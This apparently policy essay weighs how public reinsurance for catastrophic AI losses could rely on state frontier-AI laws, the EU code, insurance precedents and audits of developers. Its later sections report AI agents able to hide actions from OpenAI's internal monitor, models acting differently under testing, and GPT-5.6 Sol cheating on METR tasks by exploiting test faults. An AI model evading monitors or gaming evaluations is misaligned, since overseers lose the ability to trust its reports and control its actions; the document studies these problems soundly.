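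The European code comes closest to what a reinsurer needs to set a price. Signatories commit to estimating how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless they show that a model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies or they cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The estimates go to the AI Office, so a reinsurer in Washington would again have to ask the developer for them. It would also have to decide how far to trust a probability of disaster calculated by the company that wants the insurance.

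### Losses that the state definitions leave out

Two conditions have to hold before a risk counts as catastrophic under the state laws. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
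- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The $40 billion accident from the worked example might meet neither condition. An AI agent that knocks out payment systems through an ordinary error has not launched a cyberattack, stolen anything or clearly escaped anyone's control. Most of the loss would be lost business for shops and banks, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as property damage. A developer could therefore comply fully with its framework in all three states without considering the accident that the public layer was meant to cover.

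Correlated claims raise a similar problem. If a defect in one model costs 80,000 businesses $500,000 each, the total is also $40 billion. It is unclear whether that counts as one incident or 80,000 small ones, and a coding defect again fits none of the listed kinds of conduct.

The AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include significant effects on the EU market and on society as a whole. This breadth suits a reinsurer better, but it also gives the developer more room to decide what to look for.

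The scheme could fix the mismatch in two ways. It could cover only losses that fall within the state definition, so that the safety work and the insurance concern the same events, but the victims of the payment outage would then get nothing from the public layer. Or it could keep broad cover and require each applicant's framework to address any single defect that might cause losses above the point where public money starts. The second option fits the purpose of a backstop better, but it would need new wording because none of the state laws contains such a requirement.

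### One developer under all four

A hypothetical developer in 2028 has only one model, which it trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells in all three states and in Europe. It earned $400 million in 2027 and has no safety framework.

The developer falls below the revenue line in California, New York and Illinois. It must publish a basic report on the model, with facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and it must report serious incidents. It does not need a framework or an auditor. If the scheme's rule is "no violation of SB 53", the developer qualifies with almost no documentation. If the rule is "publishes and follows a framework as SB 53 requires of large developers", it fails unless it voluntarily takes on duties the law does not impose on it.

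The stricter wording is better because a company of this size probably couldn't pay the damages from a $40 billion accident, which makes it a poor candidate for unconditional cover. In Europe the developer's revenue makes no difference. Its model is far above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and without a safety framework the developer would fail the code.

Now suppose revenue reaches $600 million in 2028, which makes the company a large frontier developer from January 2029. It publishes a framework that promises to test in-house whether each new or substantially modified model can help with biological weapons, and to arrange outside testing "when management considers it useful". The company keeps both promises.

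A developer that relies on its own staff to test its models would pass in California and probably in New York, where the framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail". Illinois would also require it to retain an auditor from about the start of April 2029. The auditor would probably find that it complies, because the law lets a developer choose its own approach to outside testing. Under the European code it would fail for relying on its own staff, unless an exemption applied. If it had never signed the code, it could still argue to the Commission that it met the AI Act by other means, and a reinsurer would have no certificate to settle the question.

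In June 2029 a rival releases a stronger model, and the developer rushes out a major update without the biological test its framework promised. This is a violation in all three states. In California and New York, the developer would probably keep its coverage until an employee, a journalist or an official noticed the violation.

The Illinois auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit and ought to find the gap if the audit is still under way in June. If the auditor signed the report in May, the gap might not be found until the next year's audit. After finding it, the auditor would have to decide whether a developer that skipped one important test had still "substantially complied", a phrase the Act does not define. In Europe, the Commission could demand information or access to the model, but it would first need some reason to look.

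Any reinsurer that relied on these laws would therefore have to decide for itself whether a developer had complied. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and that Illinois and New York both expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. An attorney general may decline to sue for reasons unrelated to compliance, such as a shortage of staff. If the eligibility clause does not say who decides whether a developer complied, the question will probably first come up after a loss, when billions of dollars depend on the answer.

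### Who signed the European code

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

For an eligibility test, xAI's partial signature is as good as a full one, because the chapters it left out cover transparency and copyright rather than safety. Meta's refusal to sign is a harder case. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may demonstrate compliance with the AI Act through other appropriate methods. A scheme that required a signature would therefore exclude Meta for a choice that European law allows. If the scheme accepted other methods, somebody would have to judge whether they were equivalent.

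A signature is also only a promise to follow the code. Whether anyone checks depends on the Commission, which gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or have the model recalled. By December 2026 it had held these powers for four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will use them. Requests for information can also stay confidential, so even a year without a public penalty would be weak evidence that signatories were following the code.

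An American scheme would also face a political obstacle, because Congress would have to let a European regulator's interpretation of a European code influence who receives reinsurance backed by American taxpayers. A scheme run by the EU or a member state would not have this problem, and the code would be its natural starting point.

### If Congress overrides the state laws

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law on the same subject. SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a successful lawsuit or an act of Congress could make one unenforceable.

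Suppose a federal reinsurance law makes compliance with Illinois's SB 315 the condition of cover, and a later Congress preempts state laws on frontier AI. Illinois could then no longer require anyone to hire an auditor. The condition could be read to admit every developer, because nobody can violate a law that has no force, or to exclude every developer, because nobody can show compliance with it. Insurers that had copied the condition into their own policies would have the same problem in the middle of the policy year.

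Illinois, California and New York allow certain federal requirements to substitute for their own. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois emergency management agency can designate federal requirements as a substitute only if they include independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. In California and New York, federal requirements can substitute only for the states' incident reporting rules. None of these provisions would preserve the Illinois audit if Congress abolished it without replacing it.

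Congress might also keep only the weaker part of the state laws. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed these laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". If Congress took California's version as its model, developers would still have to publish and follow a framework, but they would no longer need a yearly audit, the part most useful to a reinsurer.

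The scheme can protect its eligibility standard from a ban on state regulation by copying the requirements it wants into its own statute, which would make them federal conditions on a federal benefit. The statute should copy the text as it stood on a fixed date, because a reference to SB 315 "as amended" would let Illinois legislators change who qualifies for federal money. The copied text will become outdated, so an agency would need the power to revise it.

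Private insurers could do something similar by writing the framework and the audit into their policies. American courts have sometimes treated a company's contractual promises differently from duties that a state imposes. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that federal airline law blocked claims under a state consumer statute but allowed customers to sue the airline for breaking its own agreement. Whether an AI insurance policy would get the same treatment would depend on how Congress worded the preemption clause.

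If the federal government insured developers directly, its contracts could weaken the state standard. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. An insurance contract could therefore require a developer to follow SB 53 but also suspend part of it, for example by forbidding the developer to publish its risk assessments.

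## Schemes that already tie cover or legal protection to a certificate

A developer that obeys the state laws avoids a fine but gets no insurance in return. Other schemes offer insurance or legal protection to those that pass. In the United States, liability for approved antiterrorism products is limited, and licensed nuclear plants get access to layered insurance cover. One private company insures AI agents that hold its certificate, and small British firms that pass a basic cybersecurity check get a free insurance policy.

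### The SAFETY Act

After the attacks of September 2001, makers of products such as bomb detectors feared ruinous lawsuits if a product failed during another attack. Congress responded in 2002 with the SAFETY Act, which limits a seller's liability if the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has approved its product. The Act also covers services, including stadium security and crowd control.

A seller applies in writing, and the office that runs the scheme accepts no samples. The seller of a detector typically supplies its probability of detection and false alarm rate, measured in realistic conditions, according to DHS's *FAQs*. A security firm can submit results from past jobs instead. An applicant without scientific studies can still succeed, but it must provide some evidence that its product works.

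Researchers at IDA, a nonprofit that works for DHS, do most of the review. According to Itle's insider account, *Countering Terrorism One Technology at a Time*, IDA keeps a pool of more than 100 specialists, including retired federal agents and national laboratory scientists, who score applications against criteria in the law. About 20 analysts then combine the scores with customer surveys, their own research and a study of the seller's insurance. DHS makes the decision and aims to finish within 120 days.

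Two of the eight main criteria concern whether the seller needs protection. Reviewers consider whether the seller faces an extraordinarily large or unquantifiable liability, and whether customers would probably use the product less without the Act.

A successful seller receives a "designation". DHS sets the amount of liability insurance the seller must carry, and all claimants together can recover no more than that amount from the seller after an attack. They also cannot win punitive damages. A seller can earn a further "certification" if its product will perform as intended, matches its specifications and is safe to use. Certification gives the seller a legal defence that claimants must rebut, and puts the product on a list of approved products.

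No public money is involved, so victims bear any losses above the cap. If a similar law had protected the developer in the $40 billion accident, and the developer had carried $500 million of insurance, victims could have recovered just over 1% of their losses from the developer. Treasury Secretary Bessent has rejected liability exemptions for AI developers, and a cap this low would be close to an exemption.

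A designation normally lasts five years and can be renewed, according to DHS's *Designations*. Anything a seller deploys during that time stays protected as long as it remains in use. The seller can lose its protection if it lets the required insurance lapse or makes a significant change to the product without telling DHS. When a seller reports a change, DHS can approve it and amend the protection, or require the seller to bring the product back within the approved terms. If insurance becomes too hard to obtain, the seller can ask DHS to revise the required amount.

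### How rigorous the SAFETY Act reviews are

DHS approved three technologies in 2004, 46 in 2005 and 84 in 2006, according to Nextgov's *Safety Act awards continue, although slower* (2007). By 2017 IDA had reviewed several thousand applications, which led to 934 awards. A later DHS factsheet gives a total of more than 1,200 awards. Many applications evidently fail or stall, but some may be renewals or second attempts, so these numbers do not give a reliable failure rate.

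The White House budget office (OMB) gave the programme its highest rating, "Effective", in *Science and Technology*, an assessment archived in January 2009. The rating concerns how well the programme met its goals and is not evidence that approved detectors find more bombs than unapproved ones. In January 2022 more than half of the applications under evaluation were past the deadline, although DHS cut that share to less than a quarter within a year.

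SAFETY Act reviewers have had less experience with software. In 2017, the Heritage Foundation's *Expand the SAFETY Act to Make the U.S. More Secure* found that only a small fraction of nearly 900 awards had gone to technologies that defeat malware or limit cyberattacks.

The law's first test came 15 years after Congress passed it, according to Brian Finch, a lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting*. In October 2017 a gunman fired from a Las Vegas hotel into a concert crowd. MGM Resorts owned the concert site and had hired Contemporary Services Corporation for security there. DHS had certified the firm's services less than six months before the shooting, Claims Journal (2018) reported.

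MGM sued survivors of the Las Vegas shooting in 2018, asking federal courts to rule that its contractor's certificate also protected MGM. It argued that the Act was broad enough to include a mass shooting whose motive was unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018). Finch thought MGM was reading the law far too broadly. The protection applies only if the secretary of homeland security determines that an event was an act of terrorism, and almost 11 months after the shooting the department said the secretary had made no such determination.

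The dispute is weak evidence about the quality of the vetting, because it was over whether the law applied. The contractor's approved services were physical security, access control and crowd management, so even perfect vetting by DHS might not have prevented shots from a hotel window. Similarly, an AI developer could pass a sound audit of its biological weapons safeguards and still cause a payment outage, a risk the audit didn't cover.

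Allen's proposed backstop could face a similar delay, because it also relies on an official to certify that an event qualifies. An AI scheme should probably give that official a deadline, because victims and insurers cannot plan until the official decides.

### Nuclear power: a licence, then inspections by other utilities

A US nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's staff review the design and safety analysis that the utility submits. The first operating licence can last up to 40 years, and the NRC can suspend or revoke it.

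The Price-Anderson scheme applies to every licensed nuclear plant and caps the utility's liability for an accident. In return, the utility must help pay for the private and industry layers of cover. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* now puts total cover above $16 billion, compared with the $13.5 billion used in the worked example. Unlike the $10 billion developer, a utility can't save money by staying outside the scheme, because it would have to stop running its plant.

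Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities it covers, insures the plants themselves. In 2020 AM Best, a credit rating agency, reported that NEIL wrote essentially all property insurance for US nuclear utilities. Trout explains that NEIL's members must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. A utility that left INPO would therefore risk losing the main source of insurance for its plant.

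This condition does not protect the public's cover, which comes from a separate insurer, American Nuclear Insurers. That insurer does its own inspections and shares its recommendations with policyholders.

The nuclear precedent would be more useful for AI if a poor INPO evaluation also raised a utility's NEIL premium, but there is little evidence that it does. Trout describes a membership rule and does not show that evaluation scores affect the price. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001), issued to the South Texas Project, gives an annual premium of $1,323,600, but one figure is not enough to tell whether INPO's evaluation affected it.

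NEIL's members have a financial reason to care about each other's plants. After heavy losses, NEIL can charge each member an extra premium of up to ten times its annual one, according to AM Best. In the 2001 policy the limit was five times, or up to $6.6 million for the South Texas plant. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral, so that they can pay. NEIL also employs nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses. At the time of AM Best's report, NEIL had never needed to charge the extra premium, which may be because the plants are safe or because NEIL holds plenty of capital.

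Trout cites two studies, by Rees (1996) and Gudgel (2022), that found INPO very effective at making nuclear plants safer. In one case that Rees describes, a utility ignored warnings, INPO shared them with the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

But the insurance link may have had little to do with it. In that case INPO's power came from the board and the regulator, and Trout doesn't describe a threat to the utility's cover. The industry founded INPO after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which also led the NRC to tighten its rules. Any later improvement in safety could be due to INPO, the NRC, the insurers or the utilities' fear of another accident. The record supports peer inspection backed by a strong regulator, but we can't tell from it how much the insurance condition added.

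### AIUC-1: a private certificate for AI agents

AIUC, the insurer behind the AIUC-1 standard, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding, according to Fortune (2025). Its investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

The standard has more than 50 controls, covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An applicant shows how its system meets them, then undergoes technical tests and a review of its legal and operational controls. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, gathers the audit evidence, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. CSIS calls the quarterly evaluations "third-party", which is accurate from the customer's point of view, but AIUC also wrote the standard and sells the policy.

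AIUC has reason to test carefully because it loses money if it insures a dangerous agent, but it also loses a customer if it fails an applicant. A public scheme that relied on its certificates would cover losses above AIUC's limit, which AIUC has less financial reason to prevent.

Companies need an AIUC-1 certificate to get the cover, which goes up to $50 million. AIUC adjusts the terms, including the price, to the audit results, and Insurance Journal (2025) reports that safer systems get better terms. According to a promotional profile by Why You Should Join, the policy covers losses from made-up answers, leaked data, harmful output and mistakes in using software tools. A certificate lasts a year, with technical retests at least every quarter. A company that fails to renew it presumably loses access to the cover.

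Customers of ElevenLabs, the policyholder CSIS names, use its voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling. The company says its platform powers more than three million agents. Even at that scale, most mistakes would be ones a business could compensate for, such as a wrong refund or a leaked customer record.

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes AIUC-1 as a framework for systems that browse the web and carry out tasks on their own. It does not address the risks of training a model or of having the model stolen. A test of ElevenLabs' voice agent can show whether it gives callers bad advice, but not whether the underlying model could help someone build a biological weapon.

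Trout and colleagues, who work at the company, want separate institutions for catastrophic risks. They also suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. A public backstop would exist to cover those losses.

AIUC-1 is also too new to have been tested much. A company that began selling cover in 2025 cannot yet have much claims experience, and any it has would concern everyday losses.

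### Cyber Essentials: a free policy and a 92% claim

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies organisations with basic protections against common cyberattacks. These protections include firewalls, prompt software updates and limits on who can access an account. Applicants for the ordinary certificate assess themselves, while an independent assessor tests the same protections for the stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus. Organisations must renew their certificates each year. IASME, a private company, runs the scheme for the government.

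According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation*, 27,027 organisations obtained a certificate in the year to May 2023, and 8,407 of the certificates issued were for Cyber Essentials Plus. So more than two-thirds of the certified organisations appear to have relied on self-assessment alone.

Businesses with less than £20 million in turnover automatically get £25,000 of cyber liability cover when they pass Cyber Essentials certification, according to Knowall's *How Cyber Essentials can lower your cyber insurance premiums* (2026). The cover is small, so a mistaken pass costs the insurer little. Larger firms can also get the certificate, and some insurers may charge them less for cover if they do.

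The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, based on data from the provider of the free policy. A 2026 UK government press release gives the same figure and adds "proving it works". An earlier figure of 80% came from comparing certified organisations with others that held the same insurance policy but no certificate, according to CyberSmart (2024), which sells help with certification.

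Using the same policy for both groups removes one source of error, since differences in what the policies cover cannot explain the gap. But the two groups may still differ in several ways:

- Firms that volunteer for a security certificate probably care more about security already. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, under 1%, held one in February 2024.
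- If certified firms got the policy free and the others paid for it, the payers may have bought it because they expected trouble.
- A firm that received insurance automatically may forget that it has it, or may not bother to claim for a small loss.
- Certified firms may be smaller or work in industries that criminals attack less often.

Suppose that each year 100 of every 10,000 uncertified policyholders make a claim, while only eight of every 10,000 certified ones do, a difference of 92%. If the certified firms were already so careful that only 16 would have claimed without the certificate, then the certificate prevented eight claims, and their earlier habits account for the other 84. The certificate would have cut their claims by 50%, not 92%, which is still a good result for a cheap scheme.

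The real effect could be larger or smaller than that. Researchers could estimate it better by following the same firms before and after certification, or by offering randomly selected firms free help with certification and comparing their claims with those of other firms. Surveys are less useful. CyberSmart cites one in which 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common attack, but firms that paid for a certificate have reason to think well of it.

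If certified firms make fewer claims, an insurer can charge them less even if the certificate changes nothing, because the certificate identifies careful customers. A government that wants fewer accidents needs to know what caused the difference. If it makes a voluntary certificate compulsory, careless firms will obtain it too, and the 92% gap could shrink sharply.

### Which features would suit AI developers

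| Scheme | Who examines | How long a pass lasts | Who bears losses above the holder's own cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act | DHS, with IDA's reviewers | Normally five years | Victims, because the law caps their claims |
| Nuclear licence | NRC | Up to 40 years at first | The industry pool, then the government |
| NEIL membership | INPO and NEIL's engineers | Cover renews yearly | For damage to plants, other members may pay extra premiums |
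| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with an outside auditor | One year, with quarterly retests | The customer, or victims if it cannot pay |
| Cyber Essentials | Mostly the applicant itself | One year | The firm |

The SAFETY Act's individual insurance requirement would adapt well to public AI reinsurance. An agency could decide how much private insurance each frontier developer must buy before public cover begins, and revise the amount as the market grows. It could also use the Act's criteria about need to turn away developers that can buy enough cover privately, as Abraham and Sharkey expect many firms can, and keep public money for losses that nobody else will insure.

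The duty to report changes is also worth copying, but DHS's review times are too long for AI models. A four-month review would hold up a developer that updates its model every few weeks, so the scheme would need a quick way to separate minor updates from significant ones.

An AI scheme could copy nuclear power's combination of compulsory participation, shared losses and inspectors who understand the technology. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a mutual insurer could know each of them well. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends a mandate that would lead to one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, covering a few large developers for catastrophic risks. He would bar developers from insuring themselves through captives.

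Peer inspection would be harder for the AI industry to copy. Nuclear utilities often serve different regions and have little to lose by showing another utility how they run a plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, and Trout describes a race for market share as one of the industry's main problems. OpenAI would be unlikely to want Anthropic's engineers examining its unreleased models. An AI version of INPO would probably need its own permanent staff and strict rules against sharing what they learn.

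NEIL requires members to have good credit or post collateral. A similar rule for AI developers would help ensure that members could pay when a rival has an accident, but it would exclude the developers least able to compensate their own victims. Those developers could then operate without the pool's cover unless they were required to stop.

CSIS also points out that the Price-Anderson scheme covers roughly a hundred reactors in known locations, under one regulator, and that an accident happens in one place. The losses from a faulty AI model would instead be spread over thousands of businesses with no common regulator, which makes it harder to decide who pays the first part of each loss. The spread is less of an obstacle to inspection, because the faulty model still comes from one developer, whose premises and staff an inspector can visit.

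AIUC's most useful feature is that the insurer tests the system itself instead of relying on paperwork. A public scheme could require the private insurers it reinsures to test frontier models in the same way and to bear a substantial share of any loss.

Very little of Cyber Essentials would transfer to public AI reinsurance. Self-assessment may be good enough when the cover is £25,000 and most attacks exploit well-known weaknesses, but it would not be for a public layer worth billions. A government also could not use claims to check whether an AI certificate works, because catastrophes would be too rare.

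## What audits of AI developers can and cannot show about catastrophic risk

Without past insurance claims to go by, a government would have to rely on audits of developers. Auditors can often establish whether a developer kept its promises. They can also test its safeguards, although not under every condition the safeguards will face. The government would also want to know whether the remaining risk of a catastrophe is low enough to insure, but nobody yet has a reliable way to measure that risk.

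*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. The yearly audit in Illinois is mostly a compliance review. A state that had promised to pay the top layer of a $40 billion loss would care more about adequacy.

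### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer sells an AI model to the public, while its engineers use a stronger, unreleased model to write code. In its safety framework, the developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, to block dangerous requests, and to monitor the AI agents that work inside the company.

The auditor and the developer first agree on the audit's scope. If it covers only the public model, the auditor could correctly report that the model's filters work without examining the stronger model that engineers use with fewer restrictions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error, meaning a sound finding about one part that is misleading about the whole company. The same error can occur when a developer gives an audited model a new tool, or when parts that are safe separately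 become dangerous together. A developer may also protect its public service well but its model weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how managers make safety decisions.

The auditor then needs to run the models, including versions with the filters switched off, to see what could happen if the filters failed. It also needs test logs, incident reports, records of decisions, and conversations with staff. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or stand to gain from a launch. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as auditors in other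 fields do.

In the testing stage, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests to see whether the results match. It also tries to get past the safeguards and checks that the tested model is the one customers use.

An auditor might find that the developer ran the biological test before only three of its last four releases, that testers got past the filters in six of 300 attempts, and that the company monitors 80% of its agents' activity. By skipping a test, the developer broke its promise. The six successes suggest that the filters fail about 2% of the time against people as skilled as these testers, and the company could be overlooking the 20% of agent activity it doesn't monitor. None of these figures gives the chance of a $40 billion accident, which also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how many could act on its help, and how much damage they would do.

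Vague promises leave the auditor little to check. Homewood and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's 2025 framework, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions.

Finally, the auditor writes a report. The developer can correct factual errors and ask the auditor to remove confidential details from the public version. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A public reinsurer would also need the full text, including the assumptions behind each conclusion.

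### How deep the auditor goes

A review can be very shallow. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads organisation charts and published policies, and the developer announces only that a review took place. A reinsurer would learn almost nothing from such a review. In their "comprehensive" version, technical experts join the accountants, examine monitoring systems and code, and return every 12 months. The developer shares detailed results privately with key outsiders and delays some of its plans until it complies in key areas.

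Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions. Their cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What it might conclude | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an outside connection, plus some internal documents | It found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
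| AAL-2, moderate | Months, about $1 million or more | Parts of the system's inner workings, samples of logs, incident records, staff across several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models and training data, with continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
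| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | The company complies even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

"Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026) recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It suggested that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon. A public scheme that opened in December 2026 could therefore require AAL-2 at most.

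AAL-1 would be a weak basis for public cover because the auditor takes most of the developer's statements at face value. That may be reasonable when a company invites a review out of curiosity or goodwill, but a developer that needs a pass to get billions of dollars of cover has much more reason to hide a problem. Cost is a poor argument for stopping at AAL-1, since even an audit costing several million dollars a year would cost far less than the $20 million safety measure in the earlier example. Access and skilled people are scarcer than money. Trout and some co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems or sell AI insurance, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they are candid about how little the lower levels can establish.

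### What outside reviewers have been able to see

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. They usually examined a model once and paid little attention to the company behind it. The main exceptions included government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom, which had tried arrangements with deeper access. In some of these, evaluators could see a model's written reasoning and internal company documents.

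METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI, has published the most evaluations of AI models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15, done between March 2023 and September 2026. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer, and the other three were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR takes no payment for this work, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

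In 2026 outside reviewers began to examine AI companies as well as their models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk that AI agents inside those companies would start operating outside human control. METR (2026) says its access was deep enough to state a limit on that risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. This is the best evidence that auditors can assess remaining risk. But METR's statement was an expert judgement about one kind of danger over about a month, so an insurer could not treat it as a yearly probability of loss.

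An adequacy review can also end in disagreement. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. After seeing additional non-public material, METR (2026) concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this claim, though it did not find that the risk was high. A reinsurer that required only a published risk report would have been satisfied, but reading METR's review would have given it reason to ask further questions. METR reviewed sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November.

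The most concrete findings about safeguards come from a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but only under escort and on OpenAI's devices, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions.

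CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. A reinsurer could track a figure like this from year to year to see how much activity the monitor could examine, but it would not show how often the monitor detects misconduct or how likely a disaster is.

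OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring pilot, and the public received a broad summary. The company says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

Since then, Anthropic has given six METR researchers the same access as employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a whole developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He calls the arrangement a pilot and thinks readers should treat its findings accordingly, which seems fair.

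In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Before relying on such a report, a public reinsurer would need to know which evidence Apollo had to leave out.

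### What 300 clean tests can support

Even with better access, it is statistically hard for auditors to show that a rare event is rare. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time somebody attacks it. The chance that it survives *n* independent attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is 5%, *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. An auditor who runs *n* tests without a failure can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

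If an auditor runs 300 tests without a failure, the result supports a claim that the safeguard fails less than 1% of the time. That isn't very reassuring for a popular product, since a rate just under 1% would let through almost 100 of every 10,000 attacks. To support a claim of less than one failure in 100,000, the auditor would need 300,000 tests without a failure.

Years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence. If a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is 0.2% a year, as in the earlier example, it would take about 1,500 catastrophe-free years to show with 95% confidence that the chance was no higher. Five developers together would need about 300 years, assuming they were all equally risky and their models never changed.

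The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If an auditor writes 300 versions of the same ten questions, and the model responds the same way to every version of a question, the auditor has in effect run only ten tests. Ten tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose that 1% of a model's real work consists of long tasks of a kind the auditor never tried, and that the safeguard fails in half of them. The real failure rate is then at least 0.5%. The auditor could run 300,000 tests of other kinds without a failure, report a rate below 0.001%, and be wrong by a factor of at least 500. Attackers widen this gap by searching for untested cases. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this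 among the reasons for examining more than the finished model.

If a catastrophe requires several barriers to fail, an auditor can test each barrier separately and multiply the failure rates, provided the barriers fail independently, as a pump and a backup generator might. For example, if the filters, the monitoring and the security controls each pass 300 tests, each probably fails less than 1% of the time. Multiplying three 1% rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three fail, after only 900 tests. This estimate is much less convincing when one capable system is trying to get past all the barriers, because whatever defeats the first may help defeat the others.

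### One model, three scores

Experts sometimes cannot agree on a measurement of what a model can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR measures it with more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

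In June 2026, METR applied this measure to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). The model often cheated, for instance by exploiting a fault in the test to find the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested the same way, and the score depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
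|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | none given, since the score is far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

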